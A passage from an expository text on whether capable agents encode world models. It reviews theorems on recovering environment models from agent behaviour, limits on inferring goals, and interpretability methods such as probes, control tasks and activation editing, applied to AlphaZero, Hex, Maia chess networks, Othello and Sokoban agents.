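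An imperfect robot can still give the same estimate as a perfect one. Pressing the wrong button at $k=7$ would cut the robot's chance of success from 0.617 to 0.383, a loss of 38%, and the loss at $k=6$ would be larger. A robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must therefore switch at the same point as a perfect one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give estimates from 0.55 to 0.75.

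### The experiments

For their experiments, Richens and colleagues used a simpler set of goals, in which the agent bets on a run of successes or a run of failures. A perfect robot would bet on the door opening three times in a row (0.343) rather than staying shut once (0.3), but it would not bet on four openings in a row (0.240). Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. Cifuentes (2026) later proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that with goals of this kind the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the original bound. The proof requires a failure rate below one half.

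The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes for each action. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

| Longest goals used | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
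| Depth 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| Depth 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The recovered models improved as the agents learned more, but increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference. The remaining error probably comes from the agents rather than the procedure. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If there are five equally likely outcomes, estimating each one's probability from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

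Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. Each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and used it to decide its bets. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiments are a good test of whether it can recover an existing model. They don't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one.

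### Agents that only pursue immediate results

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could give one for agents that pursue only immediate results. If a robot wants the door open at the next step and can push or pull, it only has to know which is more likely to work. If pulling works 20% of the time, the robot will push whether pushing works 30% or 70% of the time. Its choices show which action is more likely to work, but either probability by itself could have any value.

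The good regulator theorem of 1970 also has this weakness. It supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues object that the theorem would count a policy of always doing the same thing as a model.

### Unknown goals

In the door example, the researcher gives the robot its goal. With an animal, a person or the CoinRun agent, the researcher also wants to find out the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't reveal an agent's goals without some assumption about how well the agent pursues them.

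They divide a policy into a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Suppose a robot pushes the door whenever it is shut. All of these pairs fit:

- The robot values an open door and plans well.
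- It values a shut door and always does what is worst for its own goal.
- It values pushing for its own sake and takes whatever action is most rewarding at the moment.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed rule to push.

Every reward function fits an agent's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the researcher knows the entire policy and the environment.

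Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's planner and reward function. One measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A pair in which the agent values nothing and just follows the policy adds only a few lines, so it is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines, so the explanation that a robot wants the door open and plans well is about as simple as the explanation that it wants the door shut and plans backwards.

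A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of these, because it has to describe each bias in detail, including, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step is an argument rather than a proof, and the whole comparison assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

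Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. For example, anyone who concludes that the CoinRun agent wasn't trying to get the coin assumes that an agent able to dodge monsters could also reach a coin if it tried. This assumption is sensible, but the agent's behaviour can't establish it.

### Why both results can be true

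An agent's actions depend on its environment, its goal and how well it pursues that goal. Richens and colleagues infer the environment from the agent's goal and policy, assuming a limit on how badly the agent performs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider inferring the goal when the environment and policy are known, but they don't limit how badly the agent can plan.

The door example shows why the theorem limits the agent's failure rate. A robot that planned backwards would press left up to $k=6$ and right from $k=7$. The algorithm would stop at $k=1$ and estimate that the door opens 5% of the time, when it actually opens 70% of the time. But at $k=10$ this robot would bet that the door opens more than ten times in ten pushes. It would always lose that bet, while pressing left would always have won, so its failure rate is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

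Richens and colleagues argue that it is better to assume competence than a world model, because competence can be measured. However, measuring the failure rate requires knowing the best possible success rate, which usually requires knowing how the environment works. A researcher who built a maze and wants to find out what an agent has learned about it already has that knowledge. But Richens and colleagues also suggest that people could extract models from agents that know more about an environment than their supervisors do, and those supervisors may not know enough to measure the failure rate.

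The difficulty with inferring an agent's goals also applies to inferring its beliefs. If the robot switches at $k=5$, it may believe that the door opens about half the time and be betting well, or it may know the true figure and be betting badly. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure recovers the agent's beliefs if the agent performs well by the standard of those beliefs, which again assumes competence. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive limits on how well anyone can predict its actions in new environments from its past behaviour.

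### Whether real agents qualify

Few existing agents meet the theorem's assumptions. KataGo and the CoinRun agent were each trained for one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The limit on failure is also hard to meet because it has to hold for every goal in the set. KataGo's losses to ring attacks show that even a superhuman program can fail badly in unusual cases.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced this limit with an average. The proof turns on how much a wrong bet costs. At $k=6$, pressing the wrong button cuts the robot's chance of success by 46%. If it falls only 5% short of the best possible result on that goal, it can press the wrong button at most about 11% of the time. Close bets reveal less because mistakes on them cost almost nothing. With $n$ tries per bet and an average failure rate of $\bar\delta$, the average error is at most

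$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma},\quad t_\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and ½, is how far from even a bet must be to count as clear. The middle term doesn't shrink as goals get longer. If an agent's average failure rate stays the same, the bound leaves room for it to be wrong about part of its environment however long its goals are.

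Many trained agents choose partly at random, and Nayebi and Cifuentes both extended the result to them. Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that chose its button by coin toss would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about its model of the world. For ten tries at the door, the maximum error for an agent that may choose at random is about 0.32, even if it always achieves the best possible result.

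Cifuentes also proved that the theorem still holds if the robot can't see where it is. After the first button press, a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times, which is enough because the goal has no deadline. The robot only has to choose the right bet. Cifuentes points out that a deadline might make the result false. Stating the goals in terms of what the robot observes might too, because if every state looked the same to the robot, it could do as well as possible on those goals without knowing any of the probabilities.

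The theorem is therefore less surprising than it first appears, because its goals are bets on the same probabilities that the procedure recovers. An agent that bets well on whether the door will open must know roughly how often it opens. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too. That may be so, but someone still has to show that a given agent succeeds at such a set, and general skill at cleaning or fetching wouldn't be enough. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test. If every goal in a maze treats light corridors and open corridors alike, success doesn't reveal whether the agent sorts corridors by light or by openness.

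### What kind of model it is

The recovered model gives the probability of each outcome after an action but doesn't explain why it follows. Nayebi shows that even a perfect set of these probabilities isn't enough to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose pushing and pulling each open a door half the time. Those probabilities are the same whether or not the same fault blocks both, so you can't tell from them whether pulling would have worked when pushing failed.

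Richens and colleagues say plainly that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one. A robot with a list of the correct button for each value of $k$ would pass the door test perfectly. The figure 0.7 would appear nowhere in the list, and the researcher would work it out from the point where the list changes from right to left.

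Richens and colleagues also conclude that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the activations determine its policy. This is true only of the activations for many goals taken together. While the robot is deciding on one bet, its activations need only determine which button it presses.

Unlike a trained probe, the procedure works the same way for every agent and isn't fitted to any data about the environment, so the knowledge it recovers can't have come from the procedure itself. But it can miss knowledge that a probe might find, because an agent could know its environment well and still plan too badly to meet the limit on failure.

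Nayebi comes closer to a claim about internal states by considering what an agent must remember. Suppose one robot has heard the lock click and another has not, and both now see the same closed door. If their memories were identical, they would bet the same way, and one of them would do badly. Agents that do well on such bets must therefore store the two histories differently. They could still do this with a separate record for each bet. To find out whether a robot has a single estimate of how often the door opens, a researcher would have to change the part of its internal state that affects one bet and check whether its other bets on the door change to match.

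## Decoding concepts from a network's activity

Researchers have to find the part of a robot's internal state that affects its bets on a door before they can change it. They usually do this by training a probe on the activations. But a probe can find information that the agent never uses, and a careless researcher can get good probing results from a network that has learned nothing.

### Building a probe

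Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the maze agent's network carries information about dead ends.

1. She collects 10,000 mazes and labels each one 1 if the left corridor is a dead end and 0 if it isn't, with equal numbers of both.
2. She runs the agent's network on every maze and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, $z$. The network's own weights don't change.
3. She fits a classifier to 8,000 of the mazes. A *linear* probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability, $g(z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring these probabilities as close as possible to the labels.
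4. She tests the probe on the other 2,000 mazes.

Even if the probe is right 95% of the time, when guessing would be right 50%, the network may not have computed where the dead ends are. The probe is also trained, so if the layer does little more than copy the picture of the maze, a powerful probe could learn to identify the dead ends itself or memorise which mazes have them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible answers as the real one, but its labels are random, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. Suppose the 10,000 mazes are variations on 200 floor plans. The researcher tosses a coin for each plan, gives every maze with that plan the resulting label, and trains a second probe on these labels. If it gets 80% of the held-out mazes right, then

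$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the concept} - \text{accuracy on the control} = 95\% - 80\% = 15 \text{ points}$$

The first probe scored 45 points above guessing, but just 15 above a probe that could only memorise. Memorising could therefore account for 30 of the 45 points, though this doesn't show that the first probe was memorising.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred.

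| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one can learn nearly any labelling, so its success is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell words apart, which helps the probe memorise.

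The measure has a weakness for the same reason. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt to extract the tags from a language model. The method scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations represent which word the model is reading, and that word determines its random tag. A high control score can therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe, even though a control task is supposed to be unrelated to what the activations represent.

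The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control to test a specific alternative explanation for its probes' success. It studies states taken from language models while they write out their reasoning. Copying some of these states into another run leads the model to the right answer, and the paper uses probes to predict which ones will. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

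### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play, so it couldn't have picked up human concepts by imitating people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network's activations during chess training (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

Many of the labels came from another chess program, Stockfish 8. Its programmers had written formulas that score a position on features such as threats, king safety and piece mobility, and McGrath and colleagues used these scores as concepts. They added 116 concepts of their own, most of them simpler, such as whether a piece is pinned. The positions came from 100,000 human games. For most concepts, they trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others.

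Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, enough for a probe to find accidental patterns. McGrath and colleagues therefore charged the probe for every weight it used. For a concept with a numerical score $c_n$ in position $n$, the probe minimised

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z_n+b-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+|b|\big)$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights and $\lambda$ sets the charge. This pushes most weights to zero.

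They also trained probes on the raw input, the network's description of the board. No layer can contain more information about the position than the input does, but a layer can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. If a probe succeeds on the tenth layer and fails on the input, the network has done some of the computation the concept requires. If it succeeds on both, as it does for the number of each player's pieces, finding the concept in the network is little evidence that the network computes it. As a further control, they trained probes to predict random numbers.

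McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved at different stages of training. They plotted the results for each concept as a surface, with the training step along one side, the layer along the other and the probe's accuracy as the height. These "what-when-where plots" show when a concept became readable and in which layers. Stockfish's overall score for a position was almost unreadable for the first 16,000 steps. By step 64,000 of a million, $r^2$ was above 0.75 from the tenth layer. An $r^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probe accuracy for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly.

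The plots also give some hints about how the network computes. The probe for whether the opponent is threatening checkmate becomes more accurate throughout the network, which suggests that the network works out at least one of the opponent's possible moves. Accuracy for Stockfish's scores for threats and the balance of pieces peaks in an early layer and then drops sharply. The later layers may have used that information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could easily have concluded that the network never had this information.

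The probe's largest errors suggest that it was detecting AlphaZero's own evaluation. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formulas can ignore an imminent capture because its search will look further ahead, but AlphaZero's network needs to account for it more. A probe that had only learned Stockfish's formulas would not be expected to err in this direction.

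A second training run produced very similar plots, so the results aren't an accident of one run. The second run can't rule out a *confounder*, a different property that usually goes with the concept, because the same confounder could appear in both. McGrath and colleagues say that a probe can't distinguish the concept from a confounder, and that they measured correlation and "not causation in any forms".

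### Hex: comparing probes with play

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with behavioural tests. They studied a smaller AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board, and examined it at 21 stages of training. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

They tested nine concepts that books and websites teach new players. Seven are patterns that help connect pieces or block a connection. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces. The last two concern cells that are pointless to fill. One is the dead cell, which can't affect the result whoever fills it.

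For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. Boards without the pattern had the same pieces as boards with it, but the pattern's pieces were scattered so that a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. For the control, they moved the contents of each cell to a different cell, using the same rearrangement for every board, and kept the real labels. This preserves the information on the board but removes the shapes that matter in Hex. A probe that relies on what the network has learned about Hex should therefore do worse on the rearranged boards, while a probe that computed the bridges itself from a plain copy of the board would do equally well on both kinds.

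The behavioural tests used boards on which the program could win only by using the concept. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black must take the other or lose the game. Such boards were necessary because the program received a reward for winning but no extra reward for winning quickly, so on an ordinary board it might ignore a bridge simply because it had another way to win.

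By the end of training, the program used all seven connecting and blocking patterns to win, and most of the probes were clearly selective. The probes did worse on the other two concepts, and in about 25% of those tests the program filled a cell that couldn't affect the result. This is weak evidence that it lacked the concept of a dead cell, because a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won.

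The program chooses moves by tree search, which tries out possible continuations under the network's guidance. During training, the search began to pass the behavioural tests before the network's own first choice of move did, and before the probes began to improve. The network learns to imitate the moves that the search prefers, so Lovering and colleagues suggest that the concepts started in the search and passed into the network later. This is plausible, since a search can find the reply that saves a bridge by trying the alternatives, without any representation of bridges. Someone who watched only the program's final moves would therefore have attributed a concept to the network too early. The order could also partly reflect the measurements. Lovering and colleagues counted a rise of 5% as the first improvement for both the behavioural tests and the probes, but a small change in the activations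 might affect the moves before a probe could detect it.

Lovering and colleagues also admit that they haven't shown a causal link. Probe accuracy and play both improved during training, but so do most things about a program. The researchers didn't test whether the program misplays a bridge on the same boards where the probe fails to find one, or change the activations to see whether the play changed. They also point out that in all the winning tests, the right move interrupts a chain with which the opponent is about to win. The scores differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the particular pattern also mattered.

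### High selectivity with the wrong concept

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property. This claim is too strong, because a control task with random labels can't detect a confounder.

Suppose that in the researcher's 10,000 mazes, 95% of dead ends have a dark floor and 95% of open corridors have a light one. The agent's network represents floor colour but nothing about dead ends. A probe for dead ends will use the colour and score 95%. If the layer makes it hard to tell the floor plans apart, the probe for the random labels may score only 55%. Selectivity is then 40 points, which is high even though the network doesn't represent dead ends.

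Mazes in which floor colour doesn't correlate with dead ends would expose the error, as they would in a behavioural test, because the probe would be right only 50% of the time. The researchers generated the Hex boards for the purpose, so these boards partly separate the concepts from such cues. The chess positions came from real games, in which many properties occur together. Some of these properties can't be separated even in principle. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen from danger also exposes the king.

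### A dead salmon and a random network

Probes take little compute to train, so researchers tend to train many of them. A researcher who tests for 100 properties in each of 20 layers, using a 5% significance threshold, should expect about 100 false positives if the network represents none of the properties.

Neuroscientists demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to vary with the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests.

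*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The network processed 300 sentences from positive and negative film reviews. Of the many components of its activity that were tested, several correlated with the tone of the review at the usual 5% threshold. Few if any of these correlations would probably remain significant after the standard correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

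However, a probe trained on whole layers of the random network also did better than guessing, probably because random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it. "Awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, and a probe with labelled examples can learn which is which. This is again the problem Hewitt and Liang raised, in which the probe learns the task itself.

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with an explicit null hypothesis, a definite account of what the researcher would see if the claim were false. For a claim about what a network learned, the null hypothesis can be that random computation would do as well. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, trains a probe on each, and calculates

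$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies whose probe scores at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%.

This made a large difference in the paper's own tests with 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the tone of film reviews better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For grammatical tags, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. In a third test, probes on a small language model called Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word representations gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved it. The trained layers therefore contributed something, but much of the geographic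 information was already in the word representations, which the model also learned in training.

If a probe of BERT fails to beat random copies, it has found no clear sign of what the trained layers added. BERT may still have information about the tone of a review, since even the random copies have some. Other claims call for different null hypotheses. McGrath and colleagues, for example, inferred that parts of AlphaZero's network specialise in particular concepts, because a probe needs only a few activations to read them. Rotating the activations at random would keep all the information but spread it across every unit. If the probes did just as well afterwards, the inference would be wrong.

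The chess study meets this standard fairly well. Its plots start with the untrained network, which is itself a random copy, and the more complex concepts could barely be decoded from it. One or two random starting points are too few to estimate $\hat p$ properly, but the difference between almost nothing and 0.75 is hard to attribute to chance.

### The same weights at different skill levels

Two studies from 2026 examine chess networks that imitate human players of a given strength. The strength is an input, expressed as an Elo rating (higher is better), so researchers can make a network play better or worse without changing its weights.

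In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different ratings, on more than a million positions where it predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. It chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts were still right about 96% of the time at every rating, and a probe trained at one rating worked well at the others. This suggests that the network keeps track of these concepts even when it imitates a beginner.

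A network could get the same result without much understanding at low ratings. Maia-2 first processes the board in a part of the network that doesn't receive the rating, and later layers add to that part's output instead of replacing it. A low rating would have to erase the concepts to make them unreadable, and nothing in the training obviously rewards that. The result shows that the weaker moves don't come from missing information about these concepts, but it is less informative about whether the network relied on them when it played well.

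Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, using the best moves as labels. At the lowest ratings, this raised the rate of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% on new positions. But a retrained final layer is itself a linear probe for the best move, so it may have learned some of the chess during retraining. Two further results suggest that this learning doesn't explain the whole improvement. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating kept most of the improvement at lower ratings, so the activations at those ratings already contained much of the information it used, in the same form. Amplifying internal patterns related to the concepts, with the final layer unchanged, also improved the weak play, though by less. Retraining the final layer on top of a randomised network would show how much it can learn alone.

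Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used the later Maia-3, which has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Attention heads are the components that move information between squares. Litman removed each head's output in turn, an intervention and not a probe, and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

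$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The moves were forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average depth increased at each of the 18 steps between ratings. To test whether chance could explain the increases, Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times. The real increases were larger than chance would explain ($p<0.001$).

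Only part of this shift is specific to forks. In the same positions, the network's top alternative to a knight fork shifted 0.29 layers deeper, and even blunders shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. A higher rating therefore moves the computation deeper for every kind of move Litman measured, but much further for knight forks than for the rest.

A what-when-where plot for such a network might therefore correctly show where a computation matters at one rating but be wrong at another. In Maia-2, the concepts stayed equally readable at every rating, whereas in Maia-3 the layers that affected the move changed with rating. The two networks are too different to compare directly, but someone could run both methods on Maia-3. If a probe can read forks equally well from a deep layer at ratings of 700 and 2500, but removing that layer's heads affects the move only at 2500, the probe will have found information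 that the network uses only at the higher rating.

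## Changing a network's internal state to see whether its actions follow

A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about a property, and removing an attention head, as Litman did, can show that the head matters for a move. Neither test shows that the network uses a state because of what the state represents. Cutting a thermostat's power cable stops the heating, even though the cable doesn't represent the temperature.

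A more specific test is to make the state represent something false, as in the earlier example, where raising a unit's activation turns the maze agent away from an open corridor. Scrambling the activations might also change what the agent does, perhaps making it walk into a wall. So the researcher has to predict which action suits the altered state, and check that random changes of the same size produce that action less often.

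### Two ways to change a state

The simpler method adds a concept vector to the activations. A linear probe gives a score $w\cdot z+b$, and its weights $w$ can serve as the concept vector because they point in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a layer with only two activations, $z=(1.5,\,1)$, and a dead-end probe with $w=(2,\,-1)$ and $b=0$, the score is 2, which the logistic function converts to an 88% probability of a dead end. Subtracting $w$ from the activations gives $(-0.5,\,2)$ and a score of −3, or a probability of 5%. The subtraction is guaranteed to lower the probe's score, but whether it changes the agent's action depends on what the later layers do with that direction.

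The other method swaps activations between inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores the activations of one component during that run, then puts them into the same component while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. A swap can also cover just one direction in the activations, given by a vector $v$ of length 1:

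$$z_B' = z_B + (v\cdot z_A - v\cdot z_B)\,v$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the component's activations on the two inputs. The result matches $z_A$ along $v$ and $z_B$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. Swapping a whole component inserts activations the network produced, but swapping along one direction can create activations that never occur when the network runs normally.

### Editing an Othello board

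Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried this on the Othello network whose legal moves Yetman cites as evidence that it isn't a look-up table. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs, but the network was trained on lists of random legal moves that didn't include those colours. The network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and almost never afterwards.

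Li and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. One kind was linear, and the other had an extra layer that let it combine activations in more complicated ways. The table gives the error rates for the best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe did badly on the untrained network, so it wasn't simply computing the board from whatever record of the moves the activations contained.

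The researchers then edited the network's internal representation of the board. To turn a white disc black, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified the disc as black. They had to do this in several layers in a row, because later layers also use activations that still match the old board. In one game, the disc returned to its old colour one layer after the first edit, and the new colour lasted only after repeated edits.

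If the edited board had five legal moves, the network's top five predictions were checked against them, and each illegal move included or legal move left out counted as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board, and its predictions after the edit averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. No legal game can reach these boards, so the network can't have got these moves right by remembering similar games.

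Li and colleagues trained the probe only on the colours of the discs, and they chose each edit for its effect on the probe, without considering the network's moves. The network could therefore easily have failed this test.

The edits also showed which squares mattered for a given move. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves, not just legal ones.

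### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure, which had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form, depended on how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty was right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75.0% at best for black, white and empty. It was also slightly more accurate than the non-linear probe for colours, which was right about 98.7%.

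The reason is the same as in the earlier example of a property that is present when exactly one of two units is 1. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. Even if a network has one direction for whether a disc is mine or yours and another for whose turn it is, no weighted sum of the two gives the disc's colour. A linear probe trained only on black's turns should have succeeded with the original labels.

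Labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players and the network doesn't have to learn it separately for black and white. Nanda and colleagues found further signs of this labelling in the attention heads, some of which drew information only from the current player's earlier moves and others only from the opponent's.

They repeated the editing experiment by adding the "mine" or "yours" vector in every layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method of many small adjustments. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. In Othello an occupied square never becomes empty again, so the network's training included no such change.

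A probe's labels are the researcher's guess about how the network sorts things. Li and colleagues were right that no linear probe could find black and white, but concluding that the network had no simple representation of the discs would have been under-attribution. Before choosing labels, it helps to ask which distinctions the training task requires, since they may not be the colors of the discs.

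Even the better labels don't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, its activations often represented all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are empty, the network can find legal moves with simpler rules that don't need the whole board. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network evidently uses that representation late in the game, but probably uses something else as well.

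Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network organizes its information overall. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. Every model trained on all the random games made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two consecutive moves, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, and for models trained on championship games it was between 22% and 37%. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's, instead of using probes. They report up to 99% accuracy without any matched examples, and regard this as stronger evidence than probes gave that the models represent the board.

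Lining up two models gives good evidence that different models learn a similar structure. But the models all trained on the same kind of lists, so the similarity could come from regularities in the lists, and the comparison can't show that either model acts on what they share. The editing experiments are better evidence that a model acts on its internal structure. They also support the objection that the low scores Vafa and colleagues found on new tasks don't rule out an internal board that the network uses to choose legal moves. The shortcuts late in the game fit Vafa and colleagues' finding that models tend to treat different boards as alike if the same moves are legal on both.

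### Planning in Sokoban

The Othello edits changed the network's representation of the current board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change what an agent was going to do. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate program for predicting the effects of its actions. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square, and runs three rounds of computation before every move.

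Earlier research had found that agents of this design solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, as expected of a planner. Good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

They guessed that a plan would consist of two concepts for each square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which side. The other is whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each concept has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so nobody can assign them until it has finished the puzzle.

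Linear probes predicted both concepts much better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Each probe used only the 32 activations for the square it was predicting, so it had just 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about what will happen at a square in that square's activations.

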